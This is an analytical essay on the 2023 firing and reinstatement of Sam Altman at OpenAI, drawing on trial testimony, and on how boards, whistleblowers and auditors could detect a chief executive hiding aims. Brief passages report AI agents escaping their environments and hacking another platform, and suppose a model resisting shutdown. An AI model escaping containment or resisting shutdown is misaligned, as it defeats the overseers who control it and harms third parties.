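The directors heard the claim about Y Combinator from Sutskever, who had heard it from Murati, who had apparently heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He did not ask Brockman about Stripe either, although they had founded OpenAI together and sat on the same board. He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, whom he had named as present at meetings between Murati and Altman. Asked why, he said that it "didn't occur to me", and that he had fully believed what Murati was telling him.

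He had suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to other people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know if they ever did, and did not remember discussing it with them. Worry that those conversations might leak was probably a large part of the reason for involving so few people.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of roughly 70 pages at the board's request. This is probably compatible with the lower page count from Musk's lawyers, who counted only the memo about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had also sent the directors a similar memo critical of Brockman, which the lawyers had not obtained when they questioned him. If it ran to about 18 pages, the two memos would total about 70. The larger figure might instead include other documents the magazine had. Semafor's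 *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The Brockman memo is the simpler explanation, but nobody outside the case can confirm it without a public copy.

### Sutskever's second thoughts

By 2025 Sutskever was unhappy with how he and the other directors had fired Altman. He told Eddy that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had also learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Secondhand knowledge could be very useful, he said, but it should prompt further investigation.

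This was not a retraction. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view on GPT-4 Turbo, he answered "No". He had instead realized that he had never known some of the things he thought he knew. In May 2026 he confirmed to the jury that he had written the memo, including the words about lying (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*).

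His interests were mixed. He still owned a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, these financial ties would have pulled him the other way, but he also runs a competing AI company.

His regrets concern only part of the directors' evidence. Toner and McCauley knew firsthand that they had heard nothing about ChatGPT. Toner had checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, and McCauley knew what she had and had not said about Toner. Without the memo pages that came from Murati, the directors would still have had several reasons of their own to distrust Altman, but they would have lacked most of the evidence about how he treated his executives.

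### The reasons they gave under oath

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", though a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns. She had been blunter on a podcast in May 2024, saying that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board, according to Fortune (2024). She also rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors into acting.

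McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she traced to Altman's behaviour. Senior leaders were telling the board about a "toxic culture" in which others had begun to copy his dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice also reported that she worried about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the commercial company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. She thought OpenAI's structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she had "real doubts" that the directors could trust what Altman told them.

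Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another, undermined her in her job and was at times deceptive. But she wanted him to remain chief executive, and after the dismissal she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She had supplied most of the memo's screenshots but did not share Sutskever's conclusion. She may have thought a warning would have been enough, or she may have feared what the dismissal would do to the company, which she described as being at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors appear to have treated her complaints as support for a decision she did not want.

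### What the WilmerHale lawyers concluded

After Altman's return, two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation of his dismissal. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far more than the old board had done.

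They finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and they criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer. The new board declared its full confidence in him. D'Angelo, who had probably asked for Sutskever's memo and had voted for the dismissal, was still on the board when Taylor called its conclusion unanimous.

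The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal settles very little, though people often cite it as though it cleared him. Directors can dismiss a chief executive without cause, and hardly any conduct requires them to. The lawyers also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons, chiefly that Altman had not been consistently candid. They therefore accepted that the directors really had lost confidence in his candour. The summary contains no finding on whether he had deceived them, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

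A fuller account might have settled the question, but OpenAI has never published one. At the time, OODAloop (2024) reported that WilmerHale had submitted a report and that OpenAI was releasing only a summary. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz reported that the investigation had produced no written report, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had been briefed orally on the details, but a person involved disputed this. OpenAI's summary fits the later version better, since it mentions that the lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers several times but not that they wrote a report.

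If that is right, a director who joined later would have had to rely on colleagues' memories to learn what the reviewers had found in 30,000 documents. There can be legitimate legal reasons for not writing findings down, especially when lawsuits are likely, but the lack of a written record makes the review much weaker evidence in Altman's favour than its size would suggest. When Toner made her accusations publicly in 2024, Taylor replied with the same conclusions and added that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). The employees' support was real, but most of them had never seen the memo and could not have known what Altman told the board.

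### Altman's answer

Altman testified on May 12, 2026. Molo began by asking him whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

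"Miscommunication" explains the allegations about ChatGPT and the promises to Sutskever and Pachocki reasonably well, and it might explain the one about Kwon's advice on GPT-4 Turbo. It seems less plausible for the remark about McCauley, since she says she never held the opinion Altman attributed to her. A general denial was perhaps the safest course for a defendant under hostile questioning, but it leaves the specific allegations largely unanswered. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not resolve them.

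### Candour, safety and aims

The directors had a good case that Altman was not candid. Four people who had worked closely with him, in different positions, described the same habitual lack of candour under oath. Some of the incidents were omissions and some of the evidence was hearsay, but enough was first-hand that a reasonable director could have stopped relying on his word. thezvi goes further and argues that either the directors had a duty to dismiss him or they are lying about what happened, but they may have been honest and too hasty. They could have questioned Altman, interviewed the people named in the memo and still dismissed him a month later, with a much better-documented case to show the employees.

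There is less evidence about safety. According to WilmerHale, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". The directors' testimony can be consistent with this, because they complained that Altman had given false accounts of which safety reviews had taken place, which he could have done even if the products were safe. But a board charged with developing AI safely needs to know which models have passed review, so candour and safety are harder to separate than they appear in OpenAI's summary. Nobody has shown that Altman knowingly released a dangerous model or wanted to.

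The directors had almost no evidence about Altman's ultimate aims. The known allegations concern how he treated colleagues and what he told the board, not what he wanted AI to do to the world. A chief executive might resist oversight because he wants power, because he finds part-time directors slow and ill-informed, or because he sincerely believes he can serve the mission better without them. The incidents the directors knew about are consistent with any of these motives.

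In a 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives and mentioned his political goals. When Molo asked him at the trial which goals they had meant, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California.

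## Can outside directors detect an executive who hides their aims?

Even a board more experienced than OpenAI's would struggle to discover a chief executive's aims, because outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from the executive they oversee.

### How directors get their information

Most outside directors have another job, as D'Angelo did at Quora. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, so they need "an independent ally in the company".

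The chief executive or a subordinate usually drafts the agenda and the papers that directors read before a meeting. Directors can't ask about a safety review that is missing from the agenda unless they already know it exists. The chief executive also has a lot of influence over which employees speak to the board, and those employees may be reluctant to criticize the person who decides their pay. Murati's reported dispute with Altman over sharing her feedback with the directors is one example.

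Even an honest chief executive's summary has to omit nearly everything that happened in a large company since the last board meeting, so directors can't easily tell a deliberate omission from ordinary editing. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner said Sam Altman gave the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. Fortune reported that she also said he always had a convenient excuse for playing down the board's concerns. Each excuse may have sounded reasonable by itself, and directors would see a pattern only if they kept track of the excuses over several years.

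Delaware law lets directors inspect the company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their job, but this mainly helps a director who already knows which record to ask for.

Sometimes executives don't know what is happening either. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later, according to a plaintiff's account, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A board that relied entirely on management would have found out even later.

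### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Directors may also be reluctant to look for hidden aims. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) studied large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies between 1996 and 2010. It classed directors as "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that the chief executive had probably influenced their appointment. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

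Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was about two-thirds weaker when the share of co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, was one standard deviation higher. Co-opted directors did not monitor the chief executive any better when they counted as independent under the usual legal definitions. The independent directors who monitored effectively were those who had joined before the chief executive, and they made up only about a third of the average board.

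A successful chief executive stays longer and so accumulates more co-opted directors, which could produce a similar pattern even if no director had been captured. The researchers tested for this by controlling for tenure. They also looked at companies that had to add independent directors under new stock exchange rules in 2002, and their results mostly held. However, they measured forced departures crudely, counting any chief executive who left before the age of 60. They also studied financial performance and did not test whether a board that tolerates poor returns would tolerate a departure from the mission too, though that seems likely.

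Co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, have become more common in American companies since 2002, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025). Such directors may still vote against the chief executive. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, and she voted to dismiss him. The definition would also count a Class T director who joined Anthropic's board after its chief executive took office, even though the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose that director.

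### What a board can observe

Directors can obtain some kinds of evidence. They can compare an executive's statements with the facts, check whether required reviews left any record, and, like anyone else, read what the executive has published. Retaliation is harder to prove, but it tends to show up as demotions and sudden departures.

Directors can only infer a leader's ultimate aims, and a patient leader who wants AI to replace people would give them very little evidence. That leader would need money, talented staff and reliable models, as would a leader who wants AI to serve people. Both would want their products to pass safety reviews, because a disaster would set the company back. The first might even pay for research on keeping AI under human control, since controllable systems sell better.

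A loyal chief executive and one who hides their aims would start to behave differently only when the company could give an AI system something that people could not take back, such as control of its own successors' training. By then the directors might have ten years of evidence that their chief executive was loyal, but either kind of leader would have produced almost all of it.

Few people could hide a strong conviction from colleagues and friends for years without ever slipping, and many people with such convictions don't want to hide them. Richard Sutton, for example, has publicly argued for AI succession. Directors should therefore review what a candidate for chief executive wrote and said before wanting the job, which takes very little effort. But if boards began rejecting candidates for these views, ambitious people who hold them would learn to stop publishing them.

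The directors can also ask the leader directly whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and record the answer in the minutes. The leader might lie, but the board would then have a specific statement that a later witness could contradict.

### How much should one report count? An illustrative example

Suppose that 5% of leaders have values that diverge from the mission, and that the board receives a damaging report about 60% of them and 10% of the others, who may have a resentful colleague or have made an honest mistake. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

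In a hypothetical group of 1,000 leaders, 50 have values that diverge from the mission. The board receives reports about 30 of them and about 95 of the 950 loyal leaders. Of the 125 reported leaders, 30 diverge, or 24%. A report therefore makes divergence almost five times as likely, but a reported leader is still probably loyal.

A second, independent report would reach the board for about 18 of the 30 diverging leaders and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 loyal ones, raising the probability that the leader is diverging to about 65%. Each report multiplies the odds by six, because the board is six times as likely to receive one about a diverging leader (60%) as about a loyal one (10%). The odds therefore rise from 1:19 to 6:19 after the first report and 36:19 after the second. A third independent report would bring the probability to about 92%.

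Two reports are independent only if the first doesn't make the second more likely, whatever the leader is really like. If other colleagues merely repeat the first person's story, the probability stays at 24%, no matter how many do. Sutskever's memo had this weakness because most of its screenshots came from Murati. A colleague who checks the story against separate records provides new evidence, even if they reach the same conclusion.

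The example also shows how patience helps a divergent leader avoid detection. If a careful leader reduces the chance of a damaging report from 60% to 15%, one report raises the probability of divergence only from 5% to about 7%. If the chance falls to 10%, the same as for loyal leaders, the board can learn nothing about divergence from reports. An absence of reports should reassure directors only if they have good reason to think that someone would have noticed a problem and told them.

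### False alarms and waiting

If boards in this example dismissed any leader after one report, they would dismiss 125 people, 95 of them wrongly. If they waited for a second report, they would wrongly dismiss only nine or ten, but 32 of the 50 leaders whose values diverge from the mission would keep their jobs.

Which policy is better depends on how bad each mistake is. If there is a 24% chance that the leader is diverging, dismissal makes sense when keeping a diverging leader is more than about three times as bad as losing a loyal one. Someone who thinks keeping a diverging leader could end in human extinction will say that it is millions of times as bad, and might conclude that the board should dismiss anyone it has the slightest doubt about.

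This goes too far, because the board has to hire a replacement. If the replacement also has a 5% chance of diverging, dismissing a leader with no reports against them does not reduce the risk. Dismissing one with a 24% chance lowers the risk only to 5% and disrupts the company. Frequent dismissals would also lead executives to tell directors less, and they might help a competitor whose leader has no oversight.

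How long a board can safely wait depends on what the leader could do in the meantime. A month's investigation does little harm if nothing irreversible is about to happen, but a month may be too long if the company is about to give an AI system powers that it can't withdraw. A board that sees a 24% chance of divergence could forbid that one step while it looks for a second source. The leader would then know about the investigation and might conceal evidence or punish the witness, which is roughly what Sutskever feared in 2023.

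### Whistleblowers

Employees see much more than directors do, and California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some of them from retaliation when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

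The most useful provision for directors requires the company to share these anonymous reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company need not share either with an officer or director accused in the report, so a report about the chief executive could reach the outside directors without going to the chief executive first. However, the provision does not expressly forbid the company to tell the accused person, and it does not specify who should run the reporting channel.

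SB 53 covers conduct much better than aims. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law protects all employees, not just safety staff, when they report a violation of the law itself, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. This would help if a chief executive lied about a model's dangers. But an employee who heard the chief executive say privately that AI ought to replace people would have nothing to report under the law unless there was also a dangerous activity.

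A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model "evading the control" of its developer. If the chief executive deliberately gave the model control, a lawyer could argue that it had not evaded the developer's control.

LawAI also notes that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although the employee can sue for damages. In late January 2026, LawAI found that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be large enough for the anonymous-channel rule to apply, though others may have crossed the thresholds since. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is not due until 2027, so there is little public evidence yet of how employees have used the law.

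Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, the Compliance team runs an anonymous reporting line. After consulting experts, Compliance may decide that the right people are already handling a safety concern, or it may send the concern to senior leaders, an internal advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". SB 53 requires the company to share the reports it covers with directors every quarter, but company employees decide which other safety concerns the directors hear about. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had objected in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance may be somewhat better placed to handle concerns, but it is also part of the organisation that the chief executive runs.

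Anthropic's whistleblowing channel had a similar problem when the company published its policy that month. Reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, went to Jared Kaplan, the officer in charge of that policy. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies. Kaplan and Amodei are both co-founders, and she is the chief executive's sister. An employee worried about the chief executive might reasonably have hesitated to use that route. Anthropic added more reporting channels in February 2026.

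At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had still not published their full whistleblowing policies. None of the major AI companies published figures on how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. In interviews with AIWI, many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One respondent to AIWI's survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels.

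Employees' fear of retaliation for reporting concerns internally is understandable. AIWI cites figures from American securities regulators in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. That partly reflects how common internal reporting is, since about three-quarters of successful whistleblowers also started internally. Still, an employee might reasonably prefer to go to a regulator, and the directors could then be the last to know.

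In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. No court is known to have ruled on his claim. A board that hears such an allegation could ask to see the warnings and the dates, and would learn something about the company from them whether or not he wins.

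### Internal auditors and outside evaluators

Unlike whistleblowers, who must decide to speak, internal auditors have a duty to look for problems. They work for the company but report to its board, and they normally have wide access to records and staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the models, of the systems around them, and of governance, including who can approve a release or override a safety decision. Governance audits are the cheapest of the three and interfere least with the company's work.

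Auditors are especially useful for judging a chief executive's conduct. An auditor could have told OpenAI's directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint safety board, something even Sutskever did not know. Over several years, an auditor might also notice that the chief executive overrode safety staff in one direction far more often than the other. That pattern would be some evidence about the executive's aims, but greed or impatience could also produce it.

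*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) says that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports, but warns that senior management can capture the auditors. If the chief executive can cut their budget or choose their boss, they are little more independent than anyone else at the company.

AI companies had promised little internal auditing by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies, and seven received zero for involving internal auditors. The scores covered only written commitments, so some of those companies may have had auditors they did not mention. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic probably needs an internal audit team now that it has gone public. But a team that mostly checks the accounts would not tell the directors much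 about safety reviews.

Outside evaluators are more common. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test whether models have dangerous abilities or behave deceptively, and SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. If an evaluator found a serious danger that the chief executive had denied, and its report reached the directors without management editing it first, the board would have strong evidence of a false statement.

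However, these organisations mostly examine models, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking governance in the same way. Outsiders also rarely examined models that companies use internally before release. This is a serious gap, because a leader with a succession view could hand over control inside the company without releasing anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for outside review of the company's risk reports, which could help. But a reviewer who finds that a model resists being shut down can't tell from that alone whether anyone intended it.

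### Departing employees and the board's own staff

Departing employees have less to lose by being frank. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week of each other in February 2026. An outside director could have interviewed each of them privately, and could do the same with every senior researcher who leaves. These researchers might describe skipped reviews, and a few might have heard the chief executive talk candidly about humanity's future.

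There seems to be no public evidence that any AI company's outside directors routinely interview departing employees. Such interviews would have been harder at OpenAI before May 2024 because departing employees had to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares, according to The Information. People who resign are more critical than people who stay, and directors would have to allow for that. If several employees had left together after months of discussing the same grievance, their accounts would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts.

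The directors could also employ two or three engineers whom only they could dismiss, with access to release records, test results and computing logs. Toner checked the GPT-4 approvals herself, but a technical employee could make such checks every month and would know which records were missing. The closest known arrangement may be at OpenAI, which said in 2024 that it would retain outside technical and security experts to support the Safety and Security Committee. That arrangement differs somewhat because the experts are retained by the company rather than by the directors.

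Such staff would mainly reveal conduct, but they could also track how the company used its resources. For example, they could check whether research on human control of AI received the computing power the chief executive had promised it. A leader hiding a succession view could keep that promise when it required little sacrifice, so the staff would learn the most when keeping it meant delaying a product or losing ground to a competitor.

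## Why was Altman back as chief executive within five days?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday, November 17, 2023. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that he would return. The directors had used their legal power correctly, as far as anyone has shown, but they could not run OpenAI without its employees or Microsoft, its largest investor.

### Four votes out of six

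The investor Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023. That left six directors, so the four who wanted Altman out had a majority. If all three had stayed, the board would have had nine members and the four would have needed a fifth vote.

OpenAI's bylaws, adopted in January 2016, also helped the four directors. They let a majority remove any director in writing, without a meeting or advance warning, so Altman could not block his removal by refusing to sign. The four could therefore remove both Altman and Greg Brockman from the board, which left only themselves as directors.

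Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday, November 16, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that night, so she had less than a day to prepare.

### From Friday to Monday

On Friday, Murati phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if she "had been run over by a truck", according to court files that GeekWire examined.

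The directors published their announcement as soon as they had told Altman. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead, as Fortune (2023) reported. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned within hours, as did research director Jakub Pachocki and a handful of other researchers. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

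By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. One of his conditions was that those who had fired him quit. The Verge heard that employees would resign en masse if there was no deal by 5 p.m., but the deadline passed and the talks continued. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready to file on Monday morning for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

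The directors were considering a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told them over the weekend about the proposal, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks quickly ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal but remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as "a lot more supportive". He confirmed the talks to the jury in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

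Microsoft could probably have stopped a merger anyway. A 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found among the court files gave investors in the commercial company a vote on any merger in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, the directors' choice to replace Altman, was trying to rehire him. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours. When he asked how things were going, she answered "directionally very bad". The directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive, and they wanted somebody new in the job that night.

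Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned the job down. The directors gave it to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". The directors announced that they stood by the dismissal as "the only path" to defending the mission, and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

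On Monday, employees circulated a letter to the directors. The signers threatened to join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned. Murati signed first, and eventually 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed, or about 97%.

Sutskever signed as well and posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*). He had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way". He had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan. In court he called his reversal a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", according to the Observer. He also had money at stake in shares that were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though he testified that he had not worried about losing them that weekend.

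Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were three of the four remaining directors, so they could lawfully have kept Shear and refused to negotiate, but he would have had almost no staff left to manage.

### Where Altman's leverage came from

OpenAI's employees owned a stake in the commercial company, and many were about to sell some of it to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information reported that Altman's dismissal had put the sale at risk. Thrive and other investors wanted him back. Even employees who sincerely believed in OpenAI's mission could see that reinstating him was the quickest way to save the sale. The sale went ahead after he returned.

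Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's cloud computing to train and run its models. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold it in November 2023. Microsoft had little need to, because the directors knew that OpenAI could not do much without that computing power, whereas Microsoft had a way to continue without OpenAI. Nadella had once said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them". He later told Musk's lawyer Steven Molo that the remark was about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in the AI under development if OpenAI had imploded. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* gives his fuller explanation.

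Nadella testified that he made the job offers because he was afraid employees would leave for Microsoft's competitors. He said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". But Toner testified that the offers "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and gave Altman much more leverage, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Both accounts can be right, since Microsoft had good commercial reasons to hire anybody who left OpenAI, but the offers also made it much easier to leave.

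Personal loyalty is harder to measure. Brockman, Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft had offered them anything, so money does not easily explain their decision. The letter is weaker evidence of loyalty. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and once several hundred colleagues had signed, a missing name would have been conspicuous. Still, fear and money probably do not account for all 745 signatures.

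Altman also had much more influence over the public story. McCauley testified that the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice. Her testimony on this is second-hand, but other accounts describe an organised campaign. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Altman assembled advisers at his house, including the communications consultant Chris Lehane, who encouraged him to use social media, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who sent a journalist negative information about the board. Hundreds of employees supported Altman by posting hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

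The directors published very little in reply, and outsiders guessed at their reasons. Some thought the dispute was about Altman's plans for a chip company, and others that he and Sutskever disagreed over how fast to develop AI. Shear then announced that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and said he would not have taken the job without their support for commercialising OpenAI's models. This may have reassured customers, but it also meant that employees were watching their company fall apart over a dispute that, as far as they knew, was about neither safety nor the direction of the business.

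### What signing the letter cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee's shares would fetch $2 million if Altman returned and the sale went ahead, but might be worth $400,000 if he stayed away and most of the staff left. Suppose also that anyone who signed the letter would keep their word and leave if the directors refused.

| | Directors give in | Directors refuse, no Microsoft offer | Directors refuse, Microsoft matches the shares |
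|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Do not sign | $2 million | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the directors give in, the employee gets the same amount either way, so the decision matters only if they refuse. In that case, signing without a job offer could cost the employee $400,000 and a salary, but with Microsoft's offer, signing would leave the employee $1.6 million better off. Even with only a 50% chance that Microsoft would match the shares, signing is worth $1 million on average, compared with $400,000 for not signing. Signing is the better choice as long as that chance is above 20%.

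Microsoft seems to have been serious about paying. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company estimated hiring OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though senior researchers would presumably have received much more than most. Employees are unlikely to have known this figure when they signed.

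For some employees who signed, the risk was larger than the table suggests. Reiichiro Nakano, a member of the technical staff, posted that he was on a temporary work visa and partway through getting a green card. He had signed anyway and was confident that "we will be taken care of". An employee in his position would have been unlikely to threaten to resign without a large employer ready to hire him.

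Signing also became safer as more people signed. Murati's name at the top probably helped, since the directors had just trusted her to run the company.

### "Consistent with the mission"

At a meeting after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever, who was there, testified that she had put it even more directly.

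Her argument is better than it sounds, because OpenAI is only a means to its mission. If the company came to endanger that mission, a nonprofit director would have a duty to put the mission first, even if that meant losing an $86 billion business. A board that would never accept the company's destruction would also have to give in to anyone able to threaten to destroy it.

The executives rejected the argument because they thought the mission would be achieved through OpenAI. The employees who signed the letter agreed, writing that the directors' handling of the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". They had spent years on the work, and nobody had shown them a danger that would justify abandoning it. Many also stood to lose a lot of money. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right,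 but he testified that in November 2023 she "definitely" was not.

Closing OpenAI would not have stopped its work, because Altman and most of the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where no nonprofit director would have had authority over them. Others might have joined Google DeepMind or Musk's xAI. Murati feared this and asked Nadella to help keep researchers from going to "Demis or Elon". The directors would have lost their remaining influence over the technology and perhaps delayed it by a few months.

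Toner appears to have accepted this. She testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. According to Murati, the directors' attitude on Sunday had been that they "don't care if everyone quits" so long as Altman did not have his "hand on agi". By Tuesday it was clear that he might have that influence at Microsoft. That December, Toner said that a company lawyer had also tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, as Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

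A board's ultimate threat is to let the company fail rather than let a particular person run it. The threat is useful only against a leader who needs that company. If another company will hire the leader and the staff, the board can destroy its own organisation without stopping the person it fears. This is especially serious when the leader would be content for AI to replace humanity. Toner's argument is strongest in that case, because preventing that outcome would justify almost any financial loss. But the loss would achieve nothing if the leader could resume the work elsewhere the following week.

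### The settlement

On Tuesday, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on the board that would oversee him. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. According to GeekWire's later report on the unredacted texts, Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

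Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Both statements are true, but the outgoing directors needed successors Altman would accept, and Altman was asking Microsoft whether it could "live with" his proposal. The founders had set up a nonprofit board partly to keep investors from choosing the directors, yet Microsoft helped choose them without having a seat on the board.

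The final agreement made Altman chief executive again under a board of Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) reproduced a message in which Altman wrote that he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support". Meyer (2023) titled his assessment *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

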